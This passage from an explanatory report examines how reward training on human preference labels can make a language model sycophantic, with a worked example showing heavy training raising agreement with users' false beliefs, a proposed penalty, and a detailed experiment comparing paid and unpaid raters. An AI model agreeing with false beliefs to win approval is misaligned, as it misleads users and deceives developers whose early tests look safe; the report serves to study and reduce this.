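The size of the tilt depends on both how often agreeing answers win and by how much they win or lose. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers are warm and mostly harmless, and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only once in a thousand comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score is 0.33 points below that of the corrections because the dangerous answer scores so low.

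Light training on these scores makes the model slightly less agreeable, but heavy training makes it much more agreeable. A model that initially agreed 50% of the time would agree 49.7% of the time after light training (λ = 10) and 98% of the time after heavy training (λ = 0.1). Heavy training nearly eliminates the dangerous answers, so their low scores have little remaining effect and the model mostly gives the warm answers. A developer who tested the model early in training could therefore conclude that the labels were safe, even though further training would increase sycophancy.

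Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would prevent training from making the model more sycophantic, but they do not train a model with it. The method would work with either paid or unpaid labels, but the developer would need a reliable way to detect such agreement.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

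To measure the effect of payment, a developer would have to keep the prompts, answers and instructions the same while separately varying who takes part and what they earn. It could start by assigning a random sample of its users to three groups.

| Group | Invitation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asks for help, with no mention of money | None |
| B | Same as group A | $20 an hour, announced just before the first comparison |
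| C | Offers $20 an hour | $20 an hour |

People in groups A and B accept the same invitation, so a difference between their labels would show how payment affects volunteers' judgments. Groups B and C do the same work for the same money, so a difference between their labels would show how the offer changes who takes part. Surprise could make people in group B spend more time on the work than they otherwise would, although it did not seem to matter in Ho and colleagues' image-matching experiment.

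A fourth group, recruited with a promise of money and then not paid, would complete the design, but breaking that promise would be dishonest. Without that group, the experiment can't show how people who come only for the money would judge if they weren't paid. This limitation matters little, because those people wouldn't give unpaid feedback anyway.

The developer could repeat the experiment with workers from a labeling platform to see whether experienced contractors react differently. Some prompts should come from the raters themselves, because people may judge an answer differently when they have to use it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one way to do this, which is to occasionally ask users during ordinary chats to compare their current model's answer with one from a randomly chosen rival model. The raters' own prompts would differ between groups, so the developer should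 analyze them separately from the shared set.

The shared prompts should include some claims that are clearly true, some that are clearly false and some that are open to debate. Experts should sort the claims before any rater sees them. In each pair, one answer would agree with the user and the other would not, but both would be similar in length and tone. If the agreeing answers were longer, a group that preferred long answers might appear to prefer agreement.

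A study would need about 1,600 independent labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them. But if everyone judged 20 pairs and the correlation between one person's judgments were 0.1, it would need about 4,500 labels from roughly 230 people in each group. Detecting a two-point difference would take about six times as many people.

The developer should then train models on each group's labels, using the same number of labels and the same settings. It should repeat each training run several times, since two runs on the same labels can produce different models. Testers who don't know which labels a model was trained on would count how often it wrongly agreed with a user and how often it wrongly contradicted one. The developer would also train a second set of models, each on as many labels as a fixed budget could buy, to see whether any improvement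 was worth the money.

If models trained on labels from groups A and B behaved alike, but models trained on group C's labels corrected users more often, the benefit would come from the people the offer of payment attracted. The developer could then advertise the payment to users who rarely volunteer, without expecting it to change how existing volunteers judge answers.
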